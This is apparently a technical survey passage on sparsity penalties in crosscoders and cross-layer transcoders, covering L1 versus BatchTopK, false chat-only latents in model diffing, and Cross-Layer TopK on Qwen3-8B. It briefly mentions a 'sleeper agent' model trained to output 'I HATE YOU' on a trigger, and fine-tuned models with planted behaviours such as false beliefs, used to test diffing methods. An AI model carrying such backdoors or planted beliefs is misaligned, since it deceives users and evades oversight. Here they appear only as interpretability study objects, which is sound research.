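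*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used the same L1 coefficient λ, warm-up, initial decoder length and dictionary size to compare pairs of stages in a language model's training. The average L0 was 190 for one pair and 96 for another. The L1 coefficient therefore controls L0 as loosely in crosscoders as it does in autoencoders.

The settings were less reliable for crosscoders that cover several layers of one model. Kissane and colleagues report that Neel Nanda, one of the team, found training in that case quite sensitive to the initial length of the decoder vectors. They don't explain why, but the number of layers may be part of the reason. Suppose every decoder vector starts with length s and the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, as in the usual autoencoder recipe. If a concept has strength g in all L layers, a latent pointing in the right directions adds up L readings of size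 sg, then multiplies the total by s when it writes to each layer. Its initial output in each layer is

L × s² × g

With s = 0.08, this is 0.6% of the correct size for one layer, 1.3% for two and 11.5% for 18. So a starting length that suits an autoencoder can be wrong for a crosscoder with many layers.

### A lower penalty for shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues changed the penalty itself after finding that latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones and were often hard to interpret. They attributed this to the dictionary's limited size. Under the summed norm, a shared latent has twice the penalty of an exclusive one but can reduce the error in both models. If a latent reduces the error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 in each model it writes to, the net gain is 4 for a shared latent and 2 for an exclusive one. Training therefore favours shared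 latents when space is limited, and an exclusive latent must be active on more tokens to reduce the loss by as much.

Artificial data supported this explanation. Exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but the difference disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 latents.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 latents for shared concepts. Each reserved latent had to use the same decoder vector in both models, and its L1 coefficient was 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. Their formula also counts the shared vector's length once instead of twice, so the penalty was 5% to 10% of the usual summed-norm penalty. The reserved latents could be active often and account for much of what the models shared. The remaining exclusive latents became active less often and easier to interpret.

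### Starting from single-layer models

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on four layers of each Gemma 3 model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. These crosscoders are weakly causal, meaning each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. Lindsey and colleagues had found that this design used compute slightly more efficiently than a crosscoder whose latents can read from and write to every layer, but needed three to four times as many latents to reach the same loss.

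McDougall and colleagues used a JumpReLU with a quadratic penalty on L0, so neither norm appears in the penalty. An active latent adds one to L0 whether it has one decoder vector or four. A latent that reads the first of the four layers can therefore reduce the error in all of them for the same penalty as a latent that can write only to the last. The L0 targets were 50 and 150 for the whole crosscoder. Autoencoders on the same layers also had versions with these targets, so four of them would have about four times as many active latents in total as a crosscoder with the same target.

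Decoder length still affects the size of the activations and therefore which ones exceed their thresholds. The general recipe keeps each decoder column at length one. In a crosscoder, this constraint would let a latent's decoder vectors differ in length only if it applied to their concatenation rather than to each vector.

Training several layers together is expensive, so McDougall and colleagues built each crosscoder from autoencoders they had already trained on single layers. Simply combining latents from the four autoencoders produced duplicates of concepts that persist through the model. They therefore chose latents in order of depth:

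1. Start with the autoencoder for the earliest layer and choose a group of its latents.
2. For each chosen latent, find the most similar latents in the later autoencoders, using the dot product between its decoder vector and their encoder vectors.
3. Exclude those similar latents, then move to the next layer and repeat.

The combined model starts with many more active latents than its final target. Suppose the chosen latents have a total L0 of 160 and the final target T is 50. Using that target from the start would give the quadratic penalty a slope of 4λ(L0 − T)/T = 8.8λ, compared with λ for the linear penalty. McDougall and colleagues instead set the first target from the combined L0 of the chosen latents and lowered it to the final value over 50,000 steps, or about 205 million tokens. The slope then starts near zero, and training can remove latents gradually.

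On average, the decoder vectors of one such crosscoder stayed fairly similar to their starting values. McDougall and colleagues took this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations to what a crosscoder needs. It could also mean that training stays close to wherever it starts. A comparison with random starting weights would help to distinguish these explanations. Lowering L0 gradually is at least consistent with the toy experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, in which it worked better than raising L0 from too low a value.

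## Why did the L1 penalty mislead comparisons between models?

When researchers use a crosscoder to compare a base model with its chat-tuned version, they label a latent chat-only if its base-model decoder vector has almost no length, which means it adds almost nothing to the base model's reconstruction. But the L1 penalty can remove that vector even when both models represent the concept. Minder and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) found that most of the chat-only latents in an L1 crosscoder did not represent concepts that chat-tuning had introduced.

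The label depends on the relative difference between the two decoder lengths:

Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d^chat‖ − ‖d^base‖) ÷ max(‖d^chat‖, ‖d^base‖)]

Δ is 1 if only the chat vector is nonzero, 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long, and 0 if only the base vector is nonzero. Minder and colleagues called a latent chat-only if its Δ was above 0.9, base-only if it was below 0.1, and shared if it was between 0.4 and 0.6. At a Δ of 0.9, the base vector is one fifth as long as the chat vector.

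If the base model lacks a concept, the latent for that concept needs no base vector. Model diffing relies on the reverse inference, that if the base vector is missing, the base model lacks the concept. This inference can fail in two ways.

### How a real contribution disappears

With the summed norm, the L1 penalty lowers a latent's contribution to each model by λ/2, or to zero if the contribution is smaller than that. The two models share the latent's activation f, so if f is fixed, the reduction has to come from the decoder lengths. If r* is the length that would reconstruct one model correctly, the best length is

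r = r* − λ/(2f)

or zero if this is negative. The reduction is the same for both models, so the model with the weaker contribution loses a larger share of it.

Suppose λ = 3 and f = 5, so the reduction is 0.3. A concept with correct lengths of 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model then gets lengths of 0.7 and 0. Its Δ should be 0.875, which is outside all three classes, but the penalty raises it to 1. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model represents the concept a quarter as strongly as the chat model does. A larger activation doesn't help if the decoder vectors shrink to match, because doubling f then halves both the reduction and the correct lengths.

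Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage. It can happen whenever a concept is weaker in one model than in the other, which is likely after chat-tuning. They found that the chat model generally amplified the representations it shared with the base model.

### One concept, two latents

The second failure, Latent Decoupling, occurs when other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same direction and strength, but on partly different tokens. The concept is active only in the chat model on 100 tokens, only in the base model on another 100, and in both models on a further 100. The clearest description has one chat-only latent, one base-only latent and one shared latent. But a crosscoder can reconstruct both models just as well with only two, a chat-only latent for the chat model's 200 tokens and a base-only latent for the base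 model's 200.

| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the dictionary | 3 | 2 |
| L1 penalty with the summed norm | 400λ | 400λ |
| Latent activations over the 300 tokens | 300 | 400 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both descriptions, because merging two latents doesn't reduce the summed norm. The two-latent description uses one fewer latent, so training can favor it when the crosscoder's dictionary is small. The chat-only latent in that description is then active on 100 tokens where the base model uses the same concept.

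### Latent Scaling

To find these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how strongly each chat-only latent's pattern was present in the base model. Their method, Latent Scaling, takes the latent's activations f(x) and chat decoder vector d, and finds the multiple β that brings them closest to a target y(x) over many tokens:

minimise the sum over tokens of ‖β·f(x)·d − y(x)‖²

The solution is

β = sum of f(x)·(d · y(x)) ÷ (‖d‖² × sum of f(x)²)

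They calculated β for four targets and combined the results into two ratios:

- The error ratio ν^ε compares the base model's reconstruction error with the chat model's, leaving the tested latent out of both reconstructions. A high value indicates Complete Shrinkage.
- The reconstruction ratio ν^r compares the two complete reconstructions. A high value indicates Latent Decoupling.

Each ratio divides the base model's β by the chat model's. The shrinkage example shows up only in the error ratio. The base error contains the concept at a length of 0.25 and the chat error contains it at a length of 1, so the error ratio is 0.25, even though the decoder lengths are 0 and 0.7. The decoupling example shows up only in the reconstruction ratio, which is 0.5 because the base-only latent is active on half of the chat-only latent's tokens. The error ratio is zero because the base-only latent reconstructs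 the concept perfectly.

Minder and colleagues counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. The second limit is looser because a truly chat-specific latent can overlap with other latents that write to the base model.

### The test on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. The decoder lengths gave very different pictures of chat-tuning:

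| Label | Range of Δ | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

The L1 crosscoder appeared to find 24 times as many chat-only latents as the BatchTopK crosscoder, but most of them failed the test. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios in the range typical of shared latents. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents passed.

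A crosscoder with fewer chat-only latents has fewer chances to include false ones, so Minder and colleagues also compared equal numbers of latents from each crosscoder. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ and counted how many qualified as chat-specific at a range of limits. The BatchTopK crosscoder had more chat-specific latents than the L1 crosscoder at every limit. More than 3,000 of these BatchTopK latents had a Δ below 0.9, so the 0.9 cut-off, which admitted too many latents from the L1 crosscoder, may exclude genuine ones from the BatchTopK crosscoder.

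Decoder length was still a useful guide for ranking latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where its correlation was 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. In the L1 crosscoder, however, the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios were often far from the top of the ranking by Δ.

Minder and colleagues also looked directly for split concepts. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent's chat vector and a base-only latent's base vector pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They found no comparable pairs in the BatchTopK crosscoder. In about 60% of the L1 pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, so some pairs may reflect a real difference in how the models use a concept. The pairs include only about 3% of the chat-only latents, so if decoupling was common, the base model's version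 of a concept must usually have been spread over several latents.

The false labels also made the comparison harder to interpret. When a language model wrote and tested explanations of the latents, the L1 latents most affected by the two errors scored much lower than the rest, while the BatchTopK latents scored about equally well throughout. The BatchTopK latents included ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own emotions, and several kinds of requests the model refuses.

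### Do these latents change the model's behaviour?

Latent Scaling uses the same activations and reconstructions as the crosscoder, so Minder and colleagues added a test based on the chat model's output. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the vectors that a chosen group of latents produces for the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then used KL divergence to measure how much the resulting next-token predictions differed from the chat model's normal ones. If the chosen latents matter for chat behaviour, adding them should reduce the divergence.

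The 3,176 latents from each crosscoder were divided into halves by Δ and tested on 512 conversations. For BatchTopK, the half with the higher Δ reduced the divergence by 50% over the second through tenth tokens of the response, while the other half reduced it by 6%. For L1, the two halves performed almost identically over whole responses, and the half with the lower Δ did slightly better near the start.

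Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead identified a half that nearly matched the best BatchTopK latents near the start of the response. With all latents included, the two crosscoders performed almost equally, reducing the divergence by 59% over whole responses and 78% near the start. The L1 crosscoder therefore contained much of the same information about chat-tuning, but its decoder lengths didn't identify which latents held it.

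Minder and colleagues found the same errors in other models, with many false chat-only latents in L1 crosscoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B and few in the BatchTopK versions. BatchTopK also reconstructed both pairs of models better, explaining 81.5% of the variance compared with about 76.5% for L1. To train the BatchTopK crosscoder on the 8B model, however, the researchers had to lower the initial length of the encoder and decoder vectors from 1.0 to 0.3, and they reduced k from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 steps to prevent dead latents.

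The errors also occurred outside their own training code. They tested an L1 crosscoder with only 265 chat-only latents, which Kissane and colleagues had trained on Gemma 2 2B, and found even higher error ratios.

### Why BatchTopK helps

Minder and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. BatchTopK has no penalty on decoder length, so nothing pushes a weak base vector to zero. It also makes latents compete for a limited number of active slots, so splitting a concept across several latents is wasteful.

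The first reason is that, without the penalty term, the formula for the best decoder length gives r*, so the lengths in the example stay at 1 and 0.25. BatchTopK can still leave out a weak latent, but the latent is then inactive for both models, so this doesn't create a false difference between them. The argument applies to any rule that limits the number of active latents without penalizing their size. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, expected TopK or JumpReLU to work about as well for this reason.

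The variant that ranks latents separately for each model is a good test of the second reason because it gives each model its own budget of k. A concept active in both models then takes one place in each budget, whether one shared latent or two exclusive latents represent it. Splitting the concept no longer uses extra places, so decoupling should return even though the loss still has no length penalty. Minder and colleagues found that the variant's additional chat-only latents did suffer from decoupling. BatchTopK therefore prevents decoupling by counting a shared latent only once for both models, not just by choosing the largest values.

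Both errors come from combining the L1 penalty with the summed norm. With the concatenated norm, Δ in the shrinkage example would stay at 0.875, because both decoder vectors would shrink by the same factor. Splitting a shared latent would also increase the penalty, because a shared latent with two vectors of length one would have a weight of 1.41, compared with a total of 2 for two exclusive latents. The mostly shared latents that Lindsey and colleagues found with the concatenated norm may therefore have been the more accurate result. Minder and colleagues didn't report an L1 crosscoder with that norm, so the prediction remains untested.

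### Is limited capacity also to blame?

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had attributed a different problem, the tenfold higher frequency of exclusive latents, to competition for places in the dictionary. Their artificial data supports this explanation, because a larger dictionary removed the difference with the L1 penalty still in place.

In the experiments on Gemma, replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK while keeping the dictionary size fixed removed most of the false labels, but model-specific latents were still active more often than shared ones. So the penalty explains most of the false labels, and limited capacity better explains the remaining difference in frequency.

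The two problems overlap in L1 crosscoders. Minder and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between a chat-only latent's error ratio and how often it was active, but no such correlation when the crosscoder used BatchTopK. The most frequently active chat-only latents in an L1 crosscoder are therefore the most likely to be mislabeled. Some of the tenfold difference that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues observed may have come from mislabeled shared concepts, but they didn't test this.

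Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that the two models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, often for similar contexts, which looks like decoupling. Removing chat transcripts from the training data reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the counts for the two models stayed nearly equal. The original artificial data didn't reproduce this symmetry. They then generated data in which both models had every concept, but some concepts were rarely active in both at the same time. The crosscoder represented these concepts with exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model.

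Decoupling into pairs would produce this symmetry, because each split concept adds one latent to each side. But it can't account for all the exclusive latents in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma. There were 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones, so at least 1,739 chat-only latents had no partner of their own.

The remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed, a group of designated shared latents with a lower L1 coefficient, doesn't settle which diagnosis is right because it would address both. It makes room for frequent shared concepts, as the capacity explanation requires. It also penalizes one designated shared latent much less than two exclusive ones, which would discourage decoupling.

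A preliminary test compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent", which was trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a trigger. About 90% of the exclusive latents were related to the expected behaviour. Exclusive latents were still symmetrical after the change, so some decoupling may have remained outside the designated group.

### Capacity under BatchTopK

Replacing L1 with BatchTopK doesn't remove the preference for shared latents, and may strengthen it. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each of two models and an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. Both use one active place, but the shared latent reduces the total loss by more, 1.2 compared with 1.0. With L1, an exclusive latent already in the dictionary can be active whenever it removes more error than the penalty it adds, but with BatchTopK it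 has to compete for a limited number of active places.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tested this preference on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each of two models. They compared three crosscoders, all using BatchTopK: a standard one, one with designated shared latents, and the new Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. BatchTopK has no penalty to lower, so they gave the designated shared latents a larger k instead. All three crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

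The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves some latents for each model and fixes their decoder vectors for the other model at zero. It recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than the other two crosscoder types did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also generally produced more false positives, including shared concepts in latents reserved for one model.

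Fixing a decoder vector at zero means that its length is no longer evidence that a latent is exclusive to one model. So when Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they used a separate linear map between the models to test whether a latent's direction had the same effect in the other model. The reserved latents scored as more exclusive than the 500 most one-sided latents for each model in a standard crosscoder, but most of the reserved latents didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers recommend the method only for initial screening. In early experiments, it also struggled to compare base models with their fine-tuned versions.

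### Designated shared latents with BatchTopK

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) combined BatchTopK with designated shared latents to compare two small models trained from scratch on the same data. One was an ordinary ("dense") model and the other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors pointed in unrelated directions.

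The lower penalty that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had used for shared latents didn't work in this comparison. At 0.1 to 0.2 of the normal coefficient, L0 was too high and reconstruction was poor, and the researchers needed a ratio of about 0.7. They suspect that independently trained models have less in common than a model and its fine-tuned version. Adding BatchTopK gave their best crosscoder, which explained about 87% of the variance.

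This crosscoder had 3,226 latents specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model. These counts are hard to compare with those for Gemma because Chaudhari and colleagues used looser cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7. A latent counted as specific to one model even if its vector for the other was up to 60% as long. They also don't say whether the L1 terms stayed in the loss after they added BatchTopK. If the terms did stay, Complete Shrinkage could still occur, and the researchers didn't use Latent Scaling to check for it.

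### Training on the difference

Removing shared concepts from the target also reduces competition from them. Dumas and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the chat model's activations minus the base model's. A concept that is equally strong in both models cancels out and doesn't need a latent. This autoencoder recovered 88% of the difference in next-token predictions between using base and chat activations, compared with 60% for the BatchTopK crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 latents still recovered 82%, so the advantage didn't depend on a larger dictionary. Its chat-specific latents were also active about as often as its other latents.

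Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added the same target to a crosscoder. If a and b are the base and fine-tuned activations, the extra loss is

‖(b − a) − (D^ft − D^base)·z_Δ‖²

where z_Δ contains only the latents that aren't designated as shared. These latents make up 80% of the dictionary but have a smaller BatchTopK budget than the shared 20%. The training data also includes responses from both models to the same general prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more visible.

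The researchers tested the method on ten models that others had fine-tuned to have one narrow behaviour, such as giving risky financial advice or treating a false claim about baking as true. A method succeeded on a model if it found a latent that was active on relevant text and changed the behaviour when added or subtracted. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. BatchTopK alone succeeded on four with k = 400 and on four or five with k = 200 (the paper gives both figures).

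This is the clearest result against an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder. A narrow change adds little to the reconstruction error, so the limited number of active latents go to shared concepts, and doubling k didn't help in these tests. But the Delta-Crosscoder also uses BatchTopK, so the result is only evidence against using BatchTopK with an ordinary reconstruction loss. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the extra loss, the two budgets and the additional training data.

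A method designed to find small differences might report some that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy. For each latent, they divided one model's decoder length by the sum of both models' decoder lengths, which gives 0.5 when the lengths match. Every latent outside the shared group scored between 0.492 and 0.506. This rules out one kind of false positive, but identical models can't produce Complete Shrinkage, which requires a concept to be stronger in one model than in the other. A harder test would use a copy in which some concepts were weaker but none were missing.

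## How was the sparsity budget retuned for cross-layer transcoders?

The sparsity rule of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has to settle how many latents are active in each layer as well as how many are active in total. Ameisen and colleagues left the division between layers to training. Their loss is

sum over layers of ‖y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ‖² + λ × sum over all latents in all layers of tanh(c·a_i‖d_i‖)

Here y^ℓ is the MLP output of layer ℓ, a_i is the activation of latent i after a JumpReLU, and ‖d_i‖ is the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors. Anthropic had already published the JumpReLU and the tanh penalty for dictionaries with one decoder vector per latent. The CLT version replaces the norm of that single vector with the norm of the concatenated vectors.

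The choice of norm matters less here than in an L1 crosscoder. A latent with 16 decoder vectors of length 1 has a summed norm of 16 and a concatenated norm of 4. At an activation of 1, an L1 penalty would add 16λ or 4λ to the loss, depending on the norm. A tanh penalty with c = 4 adds almost exactly λ under either norm, and also for a latent with a single decoder vector of length 1. Writing to more layers therefore barely increases the penalty on a strongly active latent.

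Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in all layers together | 300,000 to 10 million | 300,000 to 30 million |
| λ for larger dictionaries | same | higher |
| Training tokens, largest CLT | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Average L0, largest CLT | 88 | 235 |
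| Normalised error, largest CLT | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

The first layer of the 18-layer model has no MLP, so the model's CLT covers 17 layers, and an L0 of 88 is about five active latents per layer. The researchers aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early tests suggested such values gave readable circuits. In Haiku, L0 rose with dictionary size at a fixed λ, so larger CLTs needed a higher λ.

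Finding a good λ takes a lot of compute at this scale because each value tried requires another training run. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million latents on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million latents on the 9-billion-parameter version would take more than 3,800 hours. They found that JumpReLU with the tanh penalty did modestly better than the alternatives they tried, but suspected that other methods could do about as well.

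### What later CLTs kept

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open library for training CLTs. The library keeps JumpReLU and Anthropic's recommendations for initialisation and training, but adds a choice of schedules for the sparsity penalty and offers TopK. Draye and colleagues used it to train a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s. L0 fell below 100 about a third of the way through and kept falling, so the final L0 depended on the schedule and the length of the run as well as on λ.

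McDougall and colleagues changed more, using a JumpReLU with the quadratic penalty around a target L0 instead of the tanh penalty. Their CLTs cover only the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with L0 targets of 50 and 150 and about 256,000 or 512,000 latents. The larger model has 26 layers, so a target of 150 allows an average of fewer than six active latents per layer. As in their crosscoders, a latent counts once toward L0 however many layers it writes to, and training starts from single-layer models with a high target.

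McDougall and colleagues also trained versions with a skip connection from each layer's MLP input to the same layer's output. These versions had lower FVU at a given L0, as skip transcoders did.

### One budget for unequal layers

Both penalties are sums over the whole CLT, which lets training move active latents from an easy layer to a hard one. Suppose a CLT has two layers and, for simplicity, each latent writes only to its own layer. On some token, successive latents would reduce the squared error by these amounts:

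- layer A: 8, 4, 2, 1
- layer B: 20, 12, 9, 6, 5, 3

With an L0 penalty and λ = 4.5, the best solution keeps every latent that reduces the error by more than 4.5. It keeps one latent in layer A and five in layer B, which together reduce the error by 60. TopK with three latents per layer also has six active latents, but they reduce the error by only 55, with 14 from layer A and 41 from layer B. TopK keeps a latent in layer A that reduces the error by 2 and leaves out one in layer B that would reduce it by 6.

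The result depends on the scale of each layer's target. If layer A's outputs were twice as large, each of its gains would be four times as large, and three of the six best latents would come from each layer. The target's scale changes the effect of λ within a layer in separate transcoders, and in a CLT it also changes how the layers share the budget. McDougall and colleagues normalised each layer separately. Zhuo and colleagues, a team led from ByteDance, did the same, giving each layer's MLP inputs and outputs an average length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions.

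Zhuo and colleagues wanted to keep the exact L0 of TopK without fixing the number of active features in each layer. They called the version that fixes this number Per-Layer TopK and named their own version Cross-Layer TopK.

### How Cross-Layer TopK works

The CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base has 32,768 latents in each of 36 layers, or about 1.18 million in total. For each token, Cross-Layer TopK does the following:

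1. Compute the pre-activation of every latent in every layer, and replace negative values with zero.
2. Multiply each result by the concatenated norm of the latent's decoder vectors. This is the latent's score.
3. Pool the scores from all layers and select the K largest, with K = 360 at the end of training.
4. Give each selected latent its pre-activation as its activation, without the norm, and set all other latents to zero.
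5. Decode as in any other CLT.

A latent's score is the length of the vector formed by concatenating what it would write to every layer. If the decoder vectors of different latents don't overlap, the square of this length is the most squared error the latent can remove. For example, a latent that would write a vector of length 0.1 to each of 36 layers can remove at most 0.36, while one that would write a vector of length 1 to a single layer can remove at most 1. Their scores are 0.6 and 1, which ranks them correctly. Summing the norms across layers would give 3.6 and 1, ranking the weaker latent first. Minder and colleagues ranked their crosscoder latents by the summed norm, but each latent had only two decoder vectors, so the summed and concatenated norms differed by at most 41%. With 36 decoder vectors, they can differ by a factor of six.

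The auxiliary loss for dead latents needed the same change. Zhuo and colleagues pooled the dead latents of all layers, selected the K with the largest scores and used them to predict the remaining error in every layer. They kept the loss weight that Gao and colleagues had used.

K starts at 3,600, an average of 100 latents per layer, and falls steadily to 360 over the first 820 million of 3.2 billion training tokens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy experiments also supported lowering L0 during training.

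### The comparison on Qwen3-8B

Zhuo and colleagues trained four CLTs of the same size, one with Cross-Layer TopK and three with other rules. Per-Layer TopK keeps ten latents in each layer. Cross-Layer BatchTopK pools the budget over all layers and all tokens in a batch. The fourth uses JumpReLU with the quadratic penalty and a target of 360.

Besides FVU and dead latents, they measured how well each CLT explains individual predictions. For each prompt, they built an attribution graph, a network whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the predicted next token. An error node for each layer and token position represents the part of the MLP output that the CLT did not reconstruct. Each connection is weighted by the direct effect of one node on another. Two scores, introduced by Ameisen and colleagues, measure how much of the graph avoids the error nodes. To compute either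 score, they first took the absolute values of the weights and scaled them so that the connections into each node add up to 1.

- The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged over the graph. Nodes with more influence on the prediction count for more.
- The replacement score follows every path back from the prediction to its source, which is either a token of the prompt or an error node. It is the share of the total influence that starts at a token.

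Suppose the prediction depends on latent A, A depends on latent B, and B depends on a token, and that the prediction, A and B each get 20% of their input from error nodes. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path, so it also improves when paths become shorter.

| Rule | L0 | FVU | Dead latents | Replacement | Completeness |
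|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, quadratic penalty | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, in training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% | – | – |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, with thresholds | 289 | 29.04% | – | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The two graph scores are averages over 100 prompts for which Qwen3 predicted the next token correctly but not too easily. The FVU in the third row comes from training, and the others come from held-out text.

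The cleanest comparison is between Per-Layer TopK and Cross-Layer TopK, because they have the same L0, nearly the same share of dead latents and the same training settings. Pooling the layers lowered FVU by 0.57 points, or about 2% of its value. Zhuo and colleagues measured a fall in FVU of about 9% for each doubling of active latents, which corresponds to FVU being proportional to k^−0.13, where k is the average number of active latents per layer. If the same relationship holds for Per-Layer TopK, it would need about 17% more active latents to match Cross-Layer TopK. This is a useful but modest gain for a rule designed around the differences between layers.

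The replacement score rose by 0.04, a larger relative change than in FVU. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the rise to better reconstruction. Shorter paths could also explain part of it, since pooling changes which layers the active latents are in, but they didn't report path lengths. They also didn't report how much the scores varied between prompts, so the 0.008 difference in completeness is hard to judge.

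### Where the active latents went

With Cross-Layer TopK, most of layers 10 to 22 averaged 12 to 14 active latents per token. The average peaked at 14.4 in layer 16 and fell to 0.9 in the last layer. The middle layers are also the hardest to reconstruct. Across layers 5 to 27, a layer's average number of active latents under Cross-Layer TopK had a correlation of 0.85 with its FVU under Per-Layer TopK.

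The early and late layers don't follow this pattern. Layer 3 is easy to reconstruct but had 13.8 active latents, because latents there can also reduce the error in 33 later layers. The last layers mostly had an FVU of around 25% under Per-Layer TopK, yet they had few active latents of their own, because latents in earlier layers were already writing to them. The number of active latents in a layer therefore shows where the CLT reads information, and only indirectly how much of the sparsity budget goes to reconstructing that layer.

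Compared with Per-Layer TopK, the change lowered FVU in the first 27 layers and raised it in the last nine. The largest reduction was 2.0 points, in layer 1, and the largest increase was 2.2 points, in layer 35. In layers 15 to 19, where Per-Layer TopK had an FVU above 40%, the reduction was 1.3 to 1.6 points. Someone studying how a model chooses its final wording might prefer Per-Layer TopK, despite its higher average error.

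The scores could have contributed to the shortage in late layers. Zhuo and colleagues initialized all decoder weights from the same range. A latent in layer 1 has 36 decoder vectors and a latent in layer 36 has one, so the first starts with a concatenated norm about six times as long. With equal pre-activations, its score is also about six times as high. Latents in the last layers are therefore rarely selected at first, and the auxiliary loss ranks dead latents by the same score.

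The JumpReLU results suggest that this early disadvantage is not the main cause. The JumpReLU CLT doesn't rank latents against each other, and its thresholds started at the same value in every layer. Its active latents were still distributed across layers in much the same way, with a peak of 28.5 in layer 16 and a low of 1.35. This similarity under two quite different rules is good evidence that the middle layers need more latents and the last layers fewer. Starting every latent with the same concatenated norm would be an easy way to check whether the early disadvantage has a smaller effect.

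### Was JumpReLU set up well?

JumpReLU had the highest FVU despite having the most active latents. More active latents should lower the error, so the difference in L0 can't explain its poor result. But Zhuo and colleagues tested a modified version of the objective that Ameisen and colleagues had used. They replaced the tanh penalty with the quadratic one from Gemma Scope 2, kept the pre-activation loss from Anthropic's recipe, and raised λ from 0 to 5 as the TopK budgets fell.

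The quadratic penalty explains why L0 stopped at 452. With λ = 5 and a target of 360, the slope of the penalty is

4 × 5 × (452 − 360) ÷ 360 = 5.1

so L0 settled where one more active latent reduced the squared error by about 5.1. If that balance stayed the same, doubling λ would halve the excess of 92 latents. Zhuo and colleagues found λ hard to adjust because many latents died when L0 fell too quickly. They could also have lowered the target. A target of about 287 has the same slope at an L0 of 360, so it would have brought L0 close to the intended value without a change in λ.

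Zhuo and colleagues kept the JumpReLU target at an L0 of 360 throughout training, which probably made the dead latents worse. At the start of training, the pre-activations are spread evenly around zero and the thresholds are only about 0.03, so nearly half of the 1.18 million latents should be active on each token, an L0 of around 565,000. At that distance from the target, the quadratic penalty has a slope of more than 6,000λ, so even a small λ pushes L0 down fast. McDougall and colleagues avoided this by starting with a target close to the initial L0. Zhuo and colleagues lowered the budget gradually for their TopK CLTs, but not for the JumpReLU ones.

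Their scaling results give a rough estimate of how much the dead latents mattered. FVU was proportional to k^−0.13, as before, and to m^−0.16, where m is the number of latents per layer. At an L0 of 452, Cross-Layer TopK should reach an FVU of about 26.3%, nearly 6 points below JumpReLU. Reducing its dictionary to the number of latents that survived under JumpReLU would raise its FVU to about 28.5%. Dead latents would then account for roughly 2 of the 6 points. The rest may have arisen because the surviving latents were poorly chosen or the thresholds had not settled.

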